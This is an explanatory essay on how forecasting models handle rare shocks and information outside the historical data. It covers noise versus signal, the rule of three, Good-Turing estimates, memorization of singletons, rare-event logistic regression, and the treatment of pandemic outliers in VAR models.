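# Learning from rare events and news outside the historical data: can forecasting models anticipate shocks?

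## What does it mean to call a shock noise?

Forecasting models use past data to estimate what a quantity will do next. Banks use them for prices and loan defaults, weather services for wind and rain, and finance ministries for growth and unemployment. The models do best on frequent events because they have more examples to learn from. But the events that matter most tend to be rare, such as a market crash, a pandemic, or a heatwave hotter than any on record. Some of these appear in the data once or twice and others never, and the earliest sign of them is often news that the dataset doesn't contain. Whoever builds a model has to decide whether such an event can inform the next forecast or is noise, an accident that no model could have predicted.

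A time series is a sequence of measurements of one quantity over time, such as daily prices or hourly temperatures. The econometrician Diebold, in a textbook on forecasting, describes three ways to forecast its next value. A point forecast is a single number, an interval forecast is a range that should contain the outcome a stated share of the time, and a density forecast is a whole probability distribution. His example is a year's growth in US output. The point forecast is 1.3%, the 90% interval is −1.7% to 4.3% (1.3% plus or minus 3%), and the density is a normal (bell-shaped) curve with mean 1.3% and standard deviation 1.83%. A forecaster can work out the other two from the density, but can't recover the density from the point forecast alone. Forecasters still mostly publish point forecasts, even though a point forecast hardly reflects tail events, the outcomes far from the centre of a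 distribution where probabilities are small.

The information set is everything a forecaster may use when making a forecast. It may include only past values of the series or other variables as well. Given this information, the point forecast with the smallest expected squared error is the conditional mean, which is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The difference between the outcome and the forecast is the forecast error, called a residual when it is calculated on the data used to fit the model. A shock is a sudden departure from the forecast that appears as a very large error.

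Nau's *Principles and risks of forecasting* (2014) splits a variable into signal, the part that a forecaster can predict, and noise, the remainder. The split depends on what information the forecast can use, so noise is the part of an outcome that can't be predicted from a given set of information. Suppose a drug company's share price drops 10% just after the company reports a failed trial, and nothing in the earlier prices pointed to the drop. For a model whose only input is past prices, the drop is noise. For a model that also uses the text of the announcement, some of the drop may be signal, provided the text arrives before the price has finished moving.

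### A worked example

Suppose a series has daily changes with mean zero and, on ordinary days, a variance (average squared distance from the mean) of 1. On a random 2% of days, an event adds +10 or −10 to the change, with equal chance. The events contribute 0.02 × 10² = 2 to the variance, which brings the total to 3, so two thirds of the variance comes from events on 2% of days. How well a forecaster can anticipate these events depends on what is known before the day begins.

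| What the forecaster knows | Point forecast on an event day | Variance to state | Average squared error over all days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past changes only | 0 | 3 every day | 3 |
| Which days have events | 0 | 101 on event days, 1 on others | 3 |
| The days, and the direction correctly three times in four | +5 or −5 | 76 on event days, 1 on others | 2.5 |
| The days and the direction | +10 or −10 | 1 every day | 1 |

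If the forecaster knows both the day and the direction, the events are no longer noise and the variance falls back to 1. Knowing only the day leaves the point forecast at zero, because a rise and a fall are equally likely, and the average squared error does not improve. The calendar of events would therefore appear worthless in a test that scored only point forecasts, but it greatly changes the forecast of risk. Without it, the forecaster states a variance of 3 every day, which is too high on 98 days in 100 and far too low on the other two. Scheduled announcements are similar, because forecasters know the date but not the result. Diebold calls these event-outcome forecasts and gives the reappointment of a Federal Reserve chairman as an example.

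Even when jumps are noise to a forecaster who has only past changes, the forecaster can badly misjudge how likely they are. If the ordinary changes follow a normal curve, the true chance of a move larger than 8 in either direction is just under 2%. A single normal curve with the correct total variance of 3 gives a chance of about 4 in a million. So a jump can be noise for the point forecast and still belong in the forecast distribution.

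The economists David Hendry and Grayham Mizon put the general point in algebra. Hendry and Mizon (2014), in *Unpredictability in Economic Analysis, Econometric Modeling and Forecasting*, compare a forecaster who has the full information X with one who has only a part of it, Z. Write ψ(X) for the best prediction from the full information, φ(Z) for the best prediction from the part, and ε for what nobody can predict. The error of the less informed forecaster is

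e = ε + [ψ(X) − φ(Z)],

and its variance is at least as large as that of ε. In the worked example φ is always zero, ψ is +10 or −10 on event days and zero otherwise, and the bracket accounts for the extra variance of 2. The less informed forecasts are still right on average and merely less precise. That reassurance holds only while the distribution stays put; once its mean moves, the forecasts can miss on the same side again and again.

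Standard model checks will not reveal the missing information. OTexts' *Evaluating the regression model*, a chapter of an online forecasting textbook, recommends looking for correlation between successive residuals, because such correlation means the model has not used all the information in the data. In the worked example, the past-changes model's residuals are uncorrelated because the events arrive at random, so the model passes the check even though an outside source could explain two thirds of its error variance. In discussing forecast evaluation, Diebold separates the question of whether the information behind a forecast was used well from the question of whether more information would have improved the forecast.

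### More data, or different data

Machine-learning researchers usually discuss the same problem as a contrast between aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. Only epistemic uncertainty is usually considered reducible. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) concludes that the distinction depends on the setting, meaning the chosen inputs, outputs and candidate models, so the same uncertainty can be aleatoric in one setting and epistemic in another. In its example, two classes of points overlap when plotted along one feature, and no rule can separate them in the overlap, however many points one collects. Adding a second feature separates the classes and removes the uncertainty.

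Even the roll of a fair die, the standard example of chance, is a physical process, as *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) points out, and someone who could measure the throw well enough might predict the face. The word "noise" is still useful even if every outcome could be predicted with enough measurement, because a forecaster can use only the measurements available before the forecast is due. For most die rolls and many shocks, no measurement that could have been available by then would help.

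The distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty helps a modeller decide what data to collect. According to *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, collecting more samples reduces epistemic uncertainty, while measuring more features of each sample reduces aleatoric uncertainty but can increase epistemic uncertainty. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) similarly divides lack of knowledge itself into a part that more of the same data would remove and a part that needs a richer source. In the worked example, another thousand days of price history would sharpen the estimate that events come on 2% of days, but would not help predict the direction of the next one. A feed of announcements might indicate the direction, but the model would have to learn to interpret announcements from about five events a year, assuming 250 trading days, which would bring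 back epistemic uncertainty.

### Three kinds of unpredictability

A forecast can fail because it lacks information. Hendry and Mizon distinguish three ways that forecasts fail, and an article on the website of the Oxford Martin School, a research institute at Oxford University, illustrates each with dice.

Intrinsic unpredictability is the ordinary randomness of a fair die. A player can calculate every probability in advance, and three sixes in a row should come up once in 216 tries on average. Hendry and Mizon call a variable intrinsically unpredictable with respect to an information set when conditioning on that information leaves its distribution unchanged. The condition applies to the whole distribution, so an unchanged mean is not enough if the variance changes. In the worked example, the calendar of events provides no information about the mean but a great deal about the variance.

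Instance unpredictability means that a known, stable distribution allows extreme draws whose timing and size are not known. For example, ten sixes in a row should come up about once in 60 million tries. If a billion people played dice every day, it would happen, but nobody could say when or to whom. Instance unpredictability matters most where the distribution has fat tails, meaning that very large outcomes are much likelier than under a normal curve. Outside a dice game, the distribution is not really known either, and forecasters have to estimate it from the few extreme draws on record. Hendry and Mizon cite the economist Robert Barro, who counted 84 consumption disasters (falls in consumption of more than 10% per head) in 21 countries over roughly 150 years.

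Extrinsic unpredictability arises when the distribution itself shifts without warning, so the calculated probabilities no longer apply. In a dice game, for example, a player might cheat with a magnet that makes sixes more likely on their own throws, and switch it off for everyone else. The other players' calculations would be correct for a fair die but wrong for this game, and they may take a long time to notice.

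The players cannot tell from one extreme outcome whether they have met bad luck or a magnet, but they can tell from several in a row. Chebyshev's inequality implies that a draw ten or more standard deviations from the mean has a probability of at most 1 in 100 under any distribution with finite variance. Two such draws in a row, if independent, have a probability of at most 1 in 10,000. In the worked example, upward events on three successive days have a probability of one in a million, so a forecaster who saw them would have good reason to suspect that the mean had moved.

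Instance and extrinsic unpredictability are harder to separate from missing information than the dice example suggests. Hendry and Mizon write that if extreme draws are truly independent of everything, no information could reveal when they will come, but that real extreme draws may not be independent. Most of Barro's disasters came from wars, and a war has causes that a consumption series does not record. Hendry and Mizon therefore imagine two information sets beyond the usual economic variables, one that would help to time the extreme draws and one that would help to anticipate shifts in the distribution. However, the information that explains a shift may become known only as the shift happens, in which case it improves the account of the past but not the forecast.

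In the sense popularized by Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a black swan is a rare event with large consequences that past experience did not lead people to expect. A grey swan is a rare event that people can imagine and reason about beforehand from what they know of its causes, even if the record contains no example. Both terms describe an observer's knowledge as much as the event, so a crash that is a black swan to one observer can be a grey swan to another. Hendry and Mizon use "black swan" more narrowly, for an extreme draw from a fat-tailed distribution.

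### Three tasks for a forecaster

"Did the model predict the shock?" can mean at least three things, and a model may succeed in one sense and fail in the others.

Foreseeing the occurrence of a shock means saying beforehand that a particular event will happen at about a particular time. Giving it the right probability is less demanding. If events arrive at random on 2% of days, a forecaster who puts the chance at 2% every day has the probability exactly right without ever foreseeing an event. Forecasting the consequences starts only once the event is known, such as an announcement or a jump in the oil price, and means predicting how far other things will move and for how long. Hendry and Mizon illustrate the difference with changes in the oil price, which are often significant in models of inflation but are at least as hard to forecast as the change in inflation itself. A model that includes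 them may trace the effects of an oil shock well without predicting the next one.

Arguments about forecasting failures often confuse these tasks. Critics may fault a model for missing an event that it had given a reasonable probability, and admirers may credit a model with predicting a shock when it only adjusted quickly afterwards.

### Four cases

How much of each task is possible depends on where the shock comes from. There are four cases, and they can look alike when the shock happens. For example, the first outcome after a shift in the mean is easy to mistake for a rare draw from the old distribution.

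- A rare draw from a stable distribution. This is the fair die that shows ten sixes. The process has not changed, so past data do bear on the odds, and a good probability is usually the most a forecaster can offer. The trouble is how few extreme draws any record contains.
- An event signalled outside the series. Past values give no hint of it, but an announcement, a calendar or some other measurement does. Whether the shock is noise then depends on whether the forecaster had that source in time and knew how to read it.
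- A change in the distribution. Hüllermeier and Waegeman's example is a coin that somebody replaces with another coin partway through the tosses. The general name is distribution shift, a change between training and use in the process that generates the data. Old frequencies now mislead, and a longer history of the old coin only makes the forecaster more confident in the wrong number.
- A kind of event never recorded. In the same example a new rule allows a toss to count as "invalid", an outcome that appears nowhere in the earlier data and so has no frequency at all. Hendry (2017), in a conference talk, held that some events are so unpredictable that nobody can assign them reasonable probabilities. If that is right, a probability for such an event has to come from something other than counting, such as knowledge of the mechanism or comparison with events of a similar kind.

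## What can be learned from an event seen once or never?

Even a record with no example of an event can put an upper limit on how often the event is likely to happen. Suppose a town's river hasn't flooded in 100 years of records. If the chance of a flood is p every year and the years are independent, the chance of a century without floods is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. At p = 1% this is 37%, so a century without floods wouldn't be unusual. At p = 3% it is about 5%. The town can therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, yearly rates above about 3%, or one flood every 33 years on average, but it can't rule out lower rates. More generally, the rule of three puts the upper 95% limit on the rate at about 3/n after n trials without an event.

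Drug researchers use the rule for side effects that no patient in a trial had. If 1,500 patients take a drug and none has a seizure, the rate could still be as high as 1 in 500. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, adds that a count of zero means little without knowing how thoroughly and for how long the investigators looked. The rule gives an upper limit, which is easy to mistake for an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that when regulators use the rule to assign frequencies, they can make some side effects look more common than they are. For the town, a reasonable single guess would be nearer 1% than 3%. Laplace's rule of succession, which assumes that every rate was equally likely beforehand, gives 1/102.

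One flood in the century proves that the river can flood, but the rate remains almost as uncertain as before. The usual 95% interval runs from about 0.03% to 5.4% a year, or from one flood in 4,000 years to one in 18.

### The chance of something new

The rule of three works only for an event that somebody has thought to look for. Alan Turing and I. J. Good found a way to estimate the probability that the next observation will be of an unseen type, without listing the possible types in advance. According to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), this probability is roughly the share of observations whose type appears exactly once. Suppose an insurer has a file of 500 factory stoppages sorted by cause, and 60 have a cause that appears only once. The Good-Turing estimate is 60/500, so there is about a 12% chance that the next stoppage will have a cause not yet in the file.

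This works because each record can be checked against the other 499 as if it were the next stoppage. For 60 of the 500 records, the others include none of the same type. If the next stoppage is like a record picked at random, there should be about a 12% chance that its type is new to the file.

Counting can give a combined probability for all the events that have never happened. The estimate doesn't indicate which new cause will turn up or how much damage it will do. It also depends on how finely the insurer classifies the stoppages, because if each one counts as its own type, the estimate is 100%. According to *NOVA* (2026), a paper on the limits of automated discovery, the error is of the order of 1/√N for N observations, which is four or five percentage points for 500 stoppages.

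An error of that size matters little when the answer is 12%, but a great deal when it is 0.2%. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) reports that no estimator can get the unseen probability right in relative terms for every possible distribution, however large the sample, so some assumption about the distribution is needed. The method is still hard to beat for estimating the probabilities of all the types, seen and unseen. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) cites a proof that, as the sample grows, a version of it does nearly as well as a hypothetical estimator that is given all the true probabilities but not which type each belongs to.

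All of this assumes independent draws from a fixed distribution, and time series often break both conditions. Suppose the insurer instead records the main cause of disruption every month for 500 months. Each month, the previous cause continues with 90% probability; otherwise, a new one is drawn at random from an enormous list. The record will contain about 50 causes, of which only about five appear in a single month. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that next month brings an unseen cause is therefore about 5/500, or 1%. The true chance is about 10%, and for a month in the distant future it is close to 100%.

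*Just Wing It* (2024) proves that in such sticky sequences the error need not shrink as the data grow. Its remedy is to remove a whole window of neighbouring months, instead of a single record, before checking whether the type appears in the rest of the file. *Estimating stationary mass, frequency by frequency* (2025) describes the windowed version as having the best achievable worst-case squared error. However, the windowed version estimates the long-run share of unseen causes, not the chance that one will appear next month.

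A longer window doesn't help if it reaches back before a change in the distribution. If engineers straightened the town's river 20 years ago, only the years since then are evidence about the present flood rate, and the upper limit on that rate rises from 3% to about 14%.

Counting past cases is also the wrong method when an unseen case follows from a known rule. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) draws on a distinction between arbitrary facts, which a model can learn only from observations, and systematic facts, which follow from underlying rules. Birthdays are arbitrary, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* uses the share of such facts that appear only once in the training data to set a lower bound on a language model's errors. A flood higher than any on record is more systematic because it follows the same hydraulics as smaller floods, so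 a physical model can assign it a probability even though no such flood has been observed.

### Fitting a case that appears once

If a type of case appears only once in the training data, a model can fit it or treat it as noise. Neural networks usually fit nearly all of their training data, including odd and mislabelled examples, and still predict well. Textbooks traditionally advise against fitting isolated cases, because a model that fits every odd case tends to predict badly. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) offers an explanation for why neural networks predict well despite doing this.

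He treats each class as a mixture of many subpopulations. Pictures of birds, for example, include many species photographed in many settings. A few subpopulations are common and a great many are rare, a pattern that researchers call a long tail. Many subpopulations will then appear exactly once in a training set of n cases, and the other cases often give too little information to predict the label of such a case. A learner that fits the case will probably get future members of the same subpopulation right. The benefit depends on how common the subpopulation is. One that makes up about 1/n of all cases will keep appearing, so fitting its single example improves accuracy, while a much rarer one may never recur. Because each has left one case in the data, the learner can't distinguish them, and it can't skip the cases that won't recur without also skipping some that will.

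Feldman turns this into a bound:

expected error ≥ best achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of singletons the learner fails to fit).

Here a singleton is a case that is the only one of its kind, and τ₁ is the average frequency of a kind, given that it appeared exactly once. If α is the frequency of a kind, then

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹].

His numerical example has 50,000 kinds and n = 50,000 training cases, and the frequency of the i-th most common kind is proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the cases are singletons, the only training cases of their kind, and each one that the learner fails to fit adds at least 0.47/n to the error on average. With ten classes, a learner that fits none of the singletons loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy on a problem where the best learner is wrong about 15% of the time.

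Fitting a singleton is still the better bet when some labels are wrong, as long as its recorded label is more likely to be right than any other. The benefit shrinks as the gap in probability between the recorded label and the next most likely one narrows. If a mislabelled case has many similar cases with correct labels, the learner can infer the right label from them and should ignore the wrong one. A singleton has no similar cases in the data, so the learner cannot tell whether its label is wrong.

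This condition is hard to meet for shocks. A rare bird is the same species in every photograph, but a currency peg that collapsed once after a fall in reserves may survive the next fall. One collapse is therefore a weak reason to forecast another, though a good reason not to put the chance at zero. Feldman's argument applies better to forecasting a shock's consequences. If a peg has collapsed only once, that episode may be the only evidence of how a collapse affects import prices, and a robust fitting method that gives isolated observations little weight would discard most of that evidence.

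### What the experiments found

To test the theory, Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, first measured how much a network memorizes each example. Their measure is how far the network's chance of labelling the example correctly drops when that example is left out of training. They trained thousands of networks on random 70% subsets of the data, then compared the networks trained on a given example with those trained without it. This avoided the millions of runs needed to retrain without each example in turn.

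Feldman and Zhang found that about 32% of the training images in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, had a memorization score of at least 0.3. Removing these images lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number at random. They then looked for single training images that made a large difference to single test images. In CIFAR-100, a smaller collection with 100 classes, they found 1,015 such pairs. The pairs involved 888 test images, 774 of which were strongly affected by only one training image. When they left out the training images in these pairs (at most 1,015 of 50,000), accuracy on the 888 test images fell from 72.14% to 45.38%. Overall accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%, and nearly all of that drop came from those 888 images.

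Part of the effect is an artefact of how people collected the photographs. The strongest influences were nearly always between near-duplicates or pictures from the same set, and a forecaster can't expect the next crisis to be a near-duplicate of the last. However, more than 80% of the influences were weaker, and most of these were between unrelated pictures of similar objects.

In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) tested the claim by suppressing memorization. They gave every training image an arbitrary extra label, which a network can recover only by remembering the individual image, and penalized the network for retaining enough detail to do so. On the full ImageNet, test accuracy rose by 1.5 points, to 68.5%. On CIFAR-100 it fell, although near-duplicates between the training and test images partly explain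 the drop. The benefit on ImageNet disappeared when the researchers trained on small fractions of the data. In a version of ImageNet with deliberately uneven class sizes, the penalized network failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training images. When the researchers added wrong labels at random, suppression helped considerably.

These results support Feldman's theory where examples are scarce, but suggest that it applies less where they are plentiful or often wrong. They are not a direct test, because Becker and colleagues measure something different from Feldman and Zhang, and the two sets of scores have a correlation of only 0.08 on CIFAR-100. Feldman and Zhang's score leaves out cases where a network retains the details of an image that it would have labelled correctly without training on it. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025)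 also says it is unclear how far the theoretical results on singletons apply to more typical datasets.

More examples reduce the need to memorize. In *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025) studied recognizing members of a cluster from n examples with d features each. In their main case, an accurate learner has to retain at least on the order of d/n bits of otherwise irrelevant detail about its training data. With one example, it must keep a large part of that example because it can't tell which features matter.

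Memorizing an example seen only once can also help a model handle combinations that never occurred. In *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025) trained small networks to add up the values of three pictured symbols. Ten of the symbols appeared exactly once in training, and the test paired them in new ways. A network that read each picture separately and added the results had a test loss of 0.18 when it memorized its training data, and 2.87 when a penalty on large weights prevented it from doing so. A network that mixed the three pictures from the start had a loss of about 23 either way. Whether a model represents events separately may therefore matter for a shock that combines two familiar ones, such as a bank run during an epidemic. The experiment was much simpler than forecasting such a shock, though, because the test reused the same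 ten pictures and the sum of three numbers has no interactions.

### Rare events with a yes-or-no answer

Many forecasts are about whether an event, such as a default or a war, will happen. When one outcome is much rarer than the other, statisticians call this class imbalance. *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (King and Zeng, 2001) uses a dataset with one observation per pair of countries for each year since the Second World War. The pair was at war in 1,042 of the 303,814 observations (0.34%). A model that always predicts "no war" is right 99.66% of the time but is useless for forecasting wars. A better model may well have lower accuracy because it raises some false alarms.

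The low percentage is not in itself the difficulty. Allison (2012), in *Logistic Regression for Rare Events*, points out that 20 events in 1,000 cases are a problem while 2,000 events in 100,000 cases are not, although the share is 2% in both. King and Zeng's mathematics agrees with him. Logistic regression, the standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, tends to underestimate the probability of rare events in small samples. In a simple case they work out, the bias in the model's constant term is roughly

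(π̄ − 0.5) / [n π̄(1 − π̄)],

where n is the number of cases and π̄ the average probability of an event. For rare events this is close to −1 divided by twice the number of events. With five events in 1,000 cases, the estimated odds come out about 10% too low. With 1,042 wars the bias is about 0.05%.

Since the events carry most of the information, a researcher can keep all of them and only a sample of the non-events. King and Zeng estimate that this can save up to 99% of the variable cost of collecting data, and that using more than about two to five non-events per event seldom helps much. Machine-learning practitioners similarly oversample, repeating the rare cases until the classes are balanced. Either way, the model learns from data in which events are far too common, so the probabilities it predicts for them are far too high.

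The remedy is called prior correction. Logistic regression gives the probability of an event as 1/(1 + e^(−xβ)), where xβ is a constant β₀ plus a weighted sum of the predictors. If τ is the true share of events in the population and ȳ their share in the training sample, the corrected constant is

β₀ − ln[ ((1 − τ)/τ) × (ȳ/(1 − ȳ)) ].

The other coefficients stay the same. Suppose a researcher trains on all 1,042 wars and an equal number of peaceful observations, so that ȳ = 0.5 and τ = 0.0034. The researcher then subtracts ln(290.6), or 5.67, from the intercept. If the balanced model gives a pair of countries an 80% chance of war, the odds are 4 to 1. Dividing them by 290.6 gives a probability of about 1.4%, which is four times the average risk.

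The correction doesn't change which pairs rank as most dangerous, and duplicating the same wars adds no information about war. The correction also requires a known τ and random selection within each group. King and Zeng warn against comparing liver-cancer patients from a local hospital with a random sample of healthy Americans, because the patients also differ in their readiness to see a doctor. If the form of the model is wrong, it can be safer to weight events by τ/ȳ and non-events by (1 − τ)/(1 − ȳ) instead of applying the correction.

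### Borrowing events from other places

Most pairs of countries have never fought, so a model of a single pair would usually have no wars to learn from. King and Zeng's dataset is usable because it pools all the pairs. Weather models trained on the whole globe also benefit from storms in other regions.

Suppose 200 towns each have 50 years of records and a true flood rate of 1% a year. About 121 will have had no flood, 61 will have had one, and 18 will have had two or more. An estimate based on a single town's record will therefore be 0%, 2%, or at least 4% a year, all of which are wrong. The combined records cover 10,000 years and about 100 floods, enough to place the rate between roughly 0.8% and 1.2%.

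That range depends on the floods being separate events. If four storms each flooded 25 towns, the pool is closer to four events than to 100. Pooling also assumes that the places are alike in whatever the model leaves out, so that the same conditions carry the same risk everywhere. Their flood rates can still differ, since a model can allow for rainfall or the height of the banks. Researchers can make this assumption more plausible by pooling only similar cases, such as pairs of countries that have real dealings with each other, which excludes pairs like Burkina Faso and St. Lucia. But as King and Zeng note, the answer then applies only to pairs of that kind.

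The data give some indication of whether the towns have similar flood rates. If 170 of the 200 towns had no floods and the other 30 had all 100, chance alone could hardly explain it. Partial pooling is a compromise that moves each town's estimate part of the way towards the average. If the average of 1% is given the same weight as 100 years of local records, a town with no floods in 50 years gets an estimate of 0.7% and a town with two gets 2%. The more the true rates differ between towns, the less weight the average should have. But if a town has no floods on record and an unusually weak levee that isn't in the data, its estimate will be below the average even though its real risk is above it.

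## Should extreme observations be left out when a model is fitted?

A single extreme month can greatly change the estimates of a model fitted to decades of data. In April 2020, the US unemployment rate rose by 10 percentage points, about 100 times its typical monthly change. Diebold, quoted in Lenza and Primiceri's *How to estimate a VAR after March 2020* (2020), called the pandemic recession "in certain respects a massive burst of noise" and worried that fitting a model to that noise would distort its estimates and therefore its forecasts.

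There is a strong case for leaving extreme months out. Most models minimize squared errors, so one error of 15 counts as much as 225 errors of 1, and the model fits many ordinary months less accurately to get a little closer to the extreme one. If the cause of the extreme month never returns, that loss of accuracy has no benefit.

Suppose a series has 200 uncorrelated monthly changes with mean zero and standard deviation 1, followed by a change of −15 and then a partial rebound of +10. A least-squares regression of each change on the previous one, fitted to the whole record, gives a coefficient of about −0.35. Because of that single pair of extreme months, the model forecasts that about a third of every change will reverse the following month.

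Dropping the −15 keeps it from distorting the coefficient but creates a problem for the forecast distribution. The table compares three models, leaving out the rebound.

| Model | 90% range for next month | Chance of a fall of 15 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve, −15 dropped (standard deviation 1) | ±1.6 | Less than 1 in 10⁵⁰ |
| Bell curve, −15 kept (standard deviation 1.45) | ±2.4 | Less than 1 in 10²⁴ |
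| Standard deviation 1, but 15 in one month out of 200 | ±1.7 | About 1 in 1,300 |

Dropping the −15 gives the right range for ordinary months but makes a repeat look impossible. Keeping it in a bell-curve model widens the range until it holds 98% of ordinary months instead of 90%, yet the event is still more than ten standard deviations from the mean. A model with occasional large-variance months avoids both errors. However, its rate of one month in 200 is only a guess based on a single case, and that case is even less of a guide to how large the next one could be.

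### Ways to limit an outlier's influence

The simplest method is to delete the observation. *Large datasets for the Euro Area and its member countries* (2024), which describes a public database, uses a common rule that defines an outlier as any value more than ten interquartile ranges from the median. The interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the data. In the example, the cut-off is about 13.5, so the rule removes the −15. The database exempts the pandemic from the rule because the shock hit most series at once, and treating it as scattered outliers could discard important economic information.

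The statistician Peter Huber proposed a compromise in the 1960s. His loss function squares small errors, but beyond a threshold, often 1.345 standard deviations, it grows only in proportion to the error. The −15 then affects the estimated average no more than a change of −1.345 would. The standard version doesn't give the coefficient the same protection, because the model also uses the −15 to predict the rebound, and the loss function limits the influence of large errors but not of large inputs. A Huber fit also doesn't estimate the probability of another such month.

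Another option is a dummy variable, which equals 1 in a chosen month and 0 in all others. Its coefficient absorbs that month's entire error, so the month's outcome no longer affects the other coefficients. Cascaldi-Garcia (2022), in *Pandemic Priors*, uses dummies for the pandemic months after finding that a handful of these months bias the estimated persistence of economic variables. A later version of the method lets the modeller choose how strongly to shrink the dummies' coefficients towards zero. If a coefficient shrinks all the way to zero, the month is treated as an ordinary observation.

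To use dummies, the modeller has to know which months to pick. Impulse indicator saturation, which Hendry and colleagues developed, searches for those months. It creates a dummy for every observation and adds them in blocks, because a regression can't estimate them all at once. In the simplest version, the modeller includes dummies for the first half of the sample and records the significant ones, does the same for the second half, and then tests all the recorded dummies together. With 201 months and a significance level of 0.5%, the search will flag about one ordinary month by chance. A run of neighbouring dummies with the same sign suggests that the average has moved, which a single dummy can't show. But the dummies apply only to past months, so the forecast distribution still doesn't allow for the next shock.

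Heavy-tailed errors do make room for it. Student's t distribution looks like a bell curve with fatter tails, and a modeller can construct it by drawing a separate variance for every month, independently of the month before. When the model is estimated, an observation r standard deviations from its forecast gets a weight of

(ν + 1) / (ν + r²),

where ν, the degrees of freedom, is smaller when the tails are fatter. With ν = 4, a change of 1 gets a weight of 1, and the −15 gets about 0.02.

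Stochastic volatility also lets the variance change, but each month's variance depends on the previous month's. Usually the logarithm of the variance follows a random walk. (GARCH, a related family of models, computes the next variance from the latest errors by a fixed formula.) Stochastic volatility suits financial crises, in which turbulent months tend to come together. After a −15, however, the model forecasts many months of large changes, so its ranges will be much too wide if the shock was a one-off.

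An early version of a paper on pandemic outliers, Carriero, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing COVID-19 Outliers in BVARs with Stochastic Volatility*, shows how the variance controls an observation's influence. Suppose each value is π times the previous value plus an error, and the modeller starts with a guess about π that has variance ω². After one new observation, the estimate of π moves from the guess towards the value that fits the observation exactly, by a fraction

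κ = ω² / (ω² + σₜ²/yₜ₋₁²),

where σₜ² is the variance of this month's error and yₜ₋₁ is last month's value. If ω is 0.2 and the other two quantities are 1, κ is about 4%. Raising this month's standard deviation to 15 cuts κ to 0.02%, and an infinite variance amounts to deletion.

The formula also shows why the month after a shock matters so much. If last month's value was −15 and this month's variance is back to 1, κ is 90%. This month is then the most informative in the record if the series responds to large shocks as it does to small ones. Otherwise, it is the most misleading.

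### The pandemic as a test

Economists tested these methods on vector autoregressions (VARs), which forecast several variables at once from the recent values of all of them. They agree that forecasters can't treat the spring of 2020 as ordinary data in a VAR with constant variance. When Lenza and Primiceri did so, the estimated effects of a rise in unemployment exploded. Hartwig (2022), in *Bayesian VARs and prior calibration in times of COVID-19*, found that the coefficient linking US employment to its value a quarter earlier fell from 1.28 to −0.12 when the data extended to early 2022. Economists disagree about what to do instead, and mostly about how wide the forecast ranges should be.

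Lenza and Primiceri fitted a model to monthly US data on employment, unemployment, consumption and prices from December 1988 to May 2020. The model multiplies the standard deviation of all shocks by a separate factor in each of March, April and May 2020, and the estimated factors were about 17, 70 and 20. Since the method divides each month's data by its factor, April 2020 gets about 1/4,900 (1/70²) of its usual weight, which is close to deletion. The estimated responses were very similar to those from a model that left out the three months, so Lenza and Primiceri concluded that dropping the months may be acceptable for estimating parameters.

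They rejected leaving out the pandemic months when the model is used for forecasting. When they projected the economy along a consensus path for unemployment, the model fitted without those months gave ranges for consumption that they considered too narrow. But with data ending in May 2020, the width of their own ranges depended on their assumption that the extra volatility would fade by about 20% a month. At that rate, shocks would still be five times their normal size in December 2020. The 2020 paper concluded that dropping the data "vastly underestimates uncertainty", while the 2022 journal version states only that doing so may underestimate uncertainty.

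In *Real-Time Forecasting with a (Standard) Mixed-Frequency VAR During a Pandemic*, Schorfheide and Song (2021) tested leaving pandemic data out of the estimation. They published forecasts of 11 US series every month from April 2020 to August 2021, using a model from before the pandemic with coefficients estimated on data from 1964 to January 2020. Each forecast still started from the latest figures, so it reflected how far the economy had fallen.

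In April 2020 the model predicted that output would fall by 2.8% in the second quarter and that unemployment would average 5.2%, but output fell by 9.4% and unemployment averaged 13.1%. In May the model was too pessimistic. It extrapolated the collapse and predicted that output would be 15–20% below its pre-pandemic level until the end of 2021. Including the crisis months in the estimation made this forecast worse, with a predicted fall of more than 40%. From July 2020, the forecasts were about as good as the median of the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly poll of economists. In this case, a model estimated without the crisis months failed to predict the shock but was able to forecast much of the recovery.

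Schorfheide and Song recommend dropping the data for March to June 2020 and keeping the later data, and they repeated this advice in the 2024 journal version. When they applied Lenza and Primiceri's method to their own model, the central forecasts for 2021 were similar but the ranges seemed unreasonably wide, because the estimated volatility faded too slowly. They judged this from plots, since 17 monthly forecasts were too few for summary statistics. Their own ranges were sometimes too narrow. For example, unemployment fell faster than the 90% range of July 2020 allowed.

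In the final version of their paper, Carriero and colleagues (2022) try to separate brief shocks from lasting turbulence. They use 16 monthly US series from March 1959 to March 2021. Their preferred model combines stochastic volatility, heavy-tailed errors and a small chance each month, for each variable, that the standard deviation is 2 to 20 times larger for that month only.

With payroll employment growth, for example, the ordinary stochastic volatility model's estimate of volatility rose from below 10 to nearly 60 in April 2020, and the model's forecasts kept it there. The outlier model's estimate jumped to about 90, but its lasting part peaked at only about 12. Both models' central forecasts for May were a fall at an annual rate of 18–20%, while a constant-variance model predicted 136%. The outlier model's forecast ranges were much narrower than those of the ordinary stochastic volatility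 model.

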